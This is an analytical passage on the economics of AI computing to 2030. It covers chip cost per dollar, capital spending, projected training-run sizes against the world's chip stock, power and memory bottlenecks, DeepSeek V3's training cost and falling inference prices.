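
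The 49% covers only chips, and land, buildings and transformers improve much more slowly. For a whole data center, the previous table suggests a gain of about 39% a year, midway between Epoch AI's two estimates. The cost of an H100-equivalent fell by almost half between the GB200, which first sold in late 2024, and Rubin, which began shipping about two years later.

A company can also get more computing per dollar by designing its own chips. At the prices Google pays its manufacturing partners, its TPU v6e provides about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as a GB300. The advantage shrinks when the cost of the whole data center is included. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of Google's later TPU v7 costs $39.0 billion, almost the same as a gigawatt of Rubin. Each TPU v7 system is much cheaper but also uses less power, so a gigawatt holds nearly three times as many.

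### The projection to 2030

Growth in the computing that companies buy depends on two numbers:

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

With capex rising 70% a year and computing power per dollar rising 30%, the computing power purchased grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). With the newer 49% gain per dollar, it grows 2.5-fold. The second result matches actual sales, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

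The compute used to train leading language models has grown twice as fast, rising about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Higher spending accounts for most of this growth, since training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. But developers of closed models have revealed very little since early 2025, so nobody outside the labs knows whether the fivefold trend still holds. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

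The next table compounds these rates over four years. The middle row uses Bank of America's forecast that data center spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.93 trillion in 2030, or about 31% a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Purchases in 2030 compared with 2026, at a 30% gain per dollar | At a 49% gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times | 4.9 times |
| 31% | 8 times | 14 times |
| 70% | 24 times | 41 times |
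| For comparison: fivefold growth in training runs | 625 times | 625 times |

Even with the faster gain per dollar, spending would have to rise 127-fold for purchases to grow 625-fold. Annual spending would go from $755 billion to $96 trillion, nearly the output of the whole world.

Training runs can grow faster than chip purchases for a while, partly because new chips add to those already installed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 13 million of them that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the total would reach about 52 million. Even if spending then stopped rising, the total would be six times as large by the end of 2030. Scrapping old chips would make little difference, because chips sold before 2025 amount to only 7 million H100-equivalents.

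A lab can also make a training run larger by giving it a bigger share of the chips the lab already has. Suppose a lab has the equivalent of 4 million H100s and trains its largest model on 200,000 of them for 100 days. The next year it could use 1 million for 100 days, making the run five times larger without buying any chips. That would leave 800,000 fewer for experiments and customers, and the lab could not repeat the step with the chips it has, because another fivefold increase would take 5 million.

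How long these two methods can sustain the fivefold trend depends on the share of the world's AI computing that one run would need. The table extends the trend from Grok 4, assuming that each run lasts 100 days and uses the chips at a quarter of their top 16-bit speed. It also assumes that the world's stock of AI computing grows as capital spending rises 70% a year and each dollar buys 30% more computing each year.

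| End of year | Largest run on trend, FLOP | H100-equivalents needed | World stock | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 million | 52 million | 5% |
| 2027 | 2.8 × 10^28 | 13 million | 124 million | 11% |
| 2028 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 65 million | 283 million | 23% |
| 2029 | 7.0 × 10^29 | 330 million | 634 million | 52% |
| 2030 | 3.5 × 10^30 | 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion | 116% |

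On these assumptions, the trend becomes implausible in 2028 or 2029 and impossible in 2030. Longer training runs or faster 8-bit arithmetic would help, but halving the number of chips needed would extend the trend by less than a year.

Epoch AI's extrapolation from November 2025 suggested that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the number in the table. If that number then grew fivefold each year, one run would use about 310 million by late 2030, or 22% of the world's stock of AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 11% to 14% of the stock for all its work. So even from the lower starting point, a single run would need a larger share of the world's AI chips than any independent lab has had in total.

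Computing power at individual sites is also growing more slowly than the trend requires. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year (Epoch AI). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the current record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Labs that want fivefold growth a year will have to train for longer or spread a training run over several sites.

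### Limits that money can't quickly remove

The projection assumes there will be enough hardware to buy with all the money. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and several things can delay it.

The first constraint is electricity. The International Energy Agency thinks grids are barely keeping pace with AI data centers. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) describes grids as a tighter bottleneck than chips. The agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts.

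Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) are far more optimistic in *Datacenters 2027*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, about as much as all the data centers that existed at the end of 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed about 25 gigawatts. In reply, the firm listed 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished, that should deliver over 24 gigawatts in 2027. They are among several hundred sites in advanced construction. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, but Gerstner's number still looks too low, because construction that satellites can photograph is better evidence than a guess.

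Local opposition can also delay projects, for example through moratoriums (temporary bans on new data centers). SemiAnalysis argues that these matter less than people think. Developers can often move to another county, although moving takes time and may put the site further from a strong grid connection. Bernstein sees companies moving abroad for similar reasons. It expects the United States to add about 26 gigawatts in 2027, while chipmakers ship enough equipment worldwide to use 43 gigawatts.

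A finished data center still needs AI chips, and the scarce inputs for those chips are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not processors. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply data fast enough to keep each processor busy, and advanced packaging joins the memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and this kind of packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. These companies can get more processors by outbidding phone makers for factory time, but they can't get much more memory or packaging by outbidding other buyers because they already buy nearly all of it.

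Money does eventually remove such limits. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raised its monthly packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis now thinks memory and processors could replace power as the biggest constraint in 2027 or 2028. A new chip factory takes four or five years, so one approved today may not help before 2030.

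### When extra spending buys no extra computing

When supply can't grow, additional money raises prices, as with high-bandwidth memory. A Rubin rack contains about 20,700 gigabytes of it. In June 2026, Bernstein put the price at nearly $17 a gigabyte but forecast that Nvidia's customers would pay about $53 in 2027. In October, it lowered that forecast to about $34.

| Price per gigabyte | Memory for one rack | Memory for a one-gigawatt site |
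|---|---|---|
| $17 | $0.34 million | $1.2 billion |
| $34 | $0.70 million | $2.5 billion |
| $53 | $1.10 million | $3.9 billion |

The site has the same computing capacity in each row. At $53, the buyer pays $2.7 billion more than at $17, or about 7% of the site's total cost, and memory makers receive most of the difference.

Memory rose from 52% of the four big designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Part of the increase paid for more memory per chip, which makes chips more useful.

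Forecasts for 2027 show the same mixture. The research firm TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise 92%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, while the number of servers rises only 36% (EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026)). This implies that the average server will cost 41% more. Some of the increase pays for more powerful racks, but TrendForce also blames shortages, especially of memory. It adds that some suppliers want payment in advance, so part of the higher capex is for equipment that will arrive later.

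Price rises reduce how much hardware each dollar buys, so capex is a poor measure of AI progress in a year when memory prices double. Suppose capex grows 70% a year and chips improve 49% a year per dollar at constant prices, but shortages raise those prices by a hypothetical 20% a year. Hardware purchases would then grow 1.7 × 1.49 ÷ 1.2, or 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Over four years, this would cut total growth from 41-fold to 20-fold, though a shortage that long would be unusual.

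### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4. The study considered four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and the delay as signals pass between chips. It found that electricity and chip production were the most likely to limit the size of training runs.

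The estimate still looks reasonable. Under the assumptions used for the table of training runs, a run of that size would need about 94 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. That would be 7% of the world's stock at the end of 2030 if capex keeps growing 70% a year, 15% under Bank of America's forecast, and 30% if it stays flat. Only the 30% share seems out of reach for one lab.

Powering the run would be difficult but possible. Rubin does 3.6 times as much computing per gigawatt as the H100 did four years earlier. Another four years of similar progress would cut the run's power needs to about 10 gigawatts, ten times what the largest sites have now. The record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), and at that rate it would pass 10 gigawatts in 2029. Several smaller sites could also share the run.

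Using 94 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about $93 billion at the yearly cost calculated earlier for a Rubin site, or $32 billion if computing gets 30% cheaper each year until 2030. The lower figure is less than OpenAI's compute bill for 2026, but it excludes experiments and inference. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate therefore depends more on whether companies keep spending enough to build the chips than on any physical barrier.

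### Whether progress needs this much hardware

In January 2025 many investors briefly decided that frontier AI did not need so much hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek then released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value.

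The $5.6 million was a real cost, but it covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. At the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up between 10% and 23% of research compute. If the same shares applied to DeepSeek, its research compute would have cost $24 million to $56 million in total, excluding staff costs.

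V3's training cost was also about what past trends predicted for a very good lab, and the surprise was mostly that DeepSeek was Chinese and published its methods. GPT-4's final run had cost around $80 million at rental prices, twice its amortized cost. V3 came 21 months later, was at least as good, and cost about a fourteenth as much, an improvement of about 4.5-fold a year. Training methods had been getting roughly three times as efficient every year, and hardware had been providing 30% to 49% more computing per dollar, which together predict an annual improvement of 3.9-fold to 4.5-fold.

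After DeepSeek released V3, spending on AI chips rose from $42 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $60 billion in the fourth, by Epoch AI's count. Labs wanted better models than V3 and could apply DeepSeek's methods to far more chips, so cheaper training made each chip more valuable to them and didn't reduce total spending.

The cost of using AI has fallen even faster than the cost of training it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower drop of 5- to 10-fold in tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Chips that get 30% to 49% cheaper explain only a small part of a 13-fold drop. The remaining nine- or tenfold drop has to come from smaller and better-trained models, more efficient software and thinner profit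 margins.

These figures describe the price of a level of ability that some model has already reached. They don't show that the next level will be cheap to reach first. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so running costs have risen at the frontier while the price of existing abilities has fallen.

Efficiency gains are therefore more useful for sustaining progress when funding slows than for replacing hardware. A rival with the same methods and ten times the chips will probably train a better model, so labs have a reason to buy more chips as long as customers pay extra for the best model.

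But the falling prices make those chips harder to pay for. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A 13-fold annual decline cuts the price of a given ability by more than half in four months. A lab that spends billions of dollars on a training run therefore has about four months to charge a premium for the model before a free one can do the same work.
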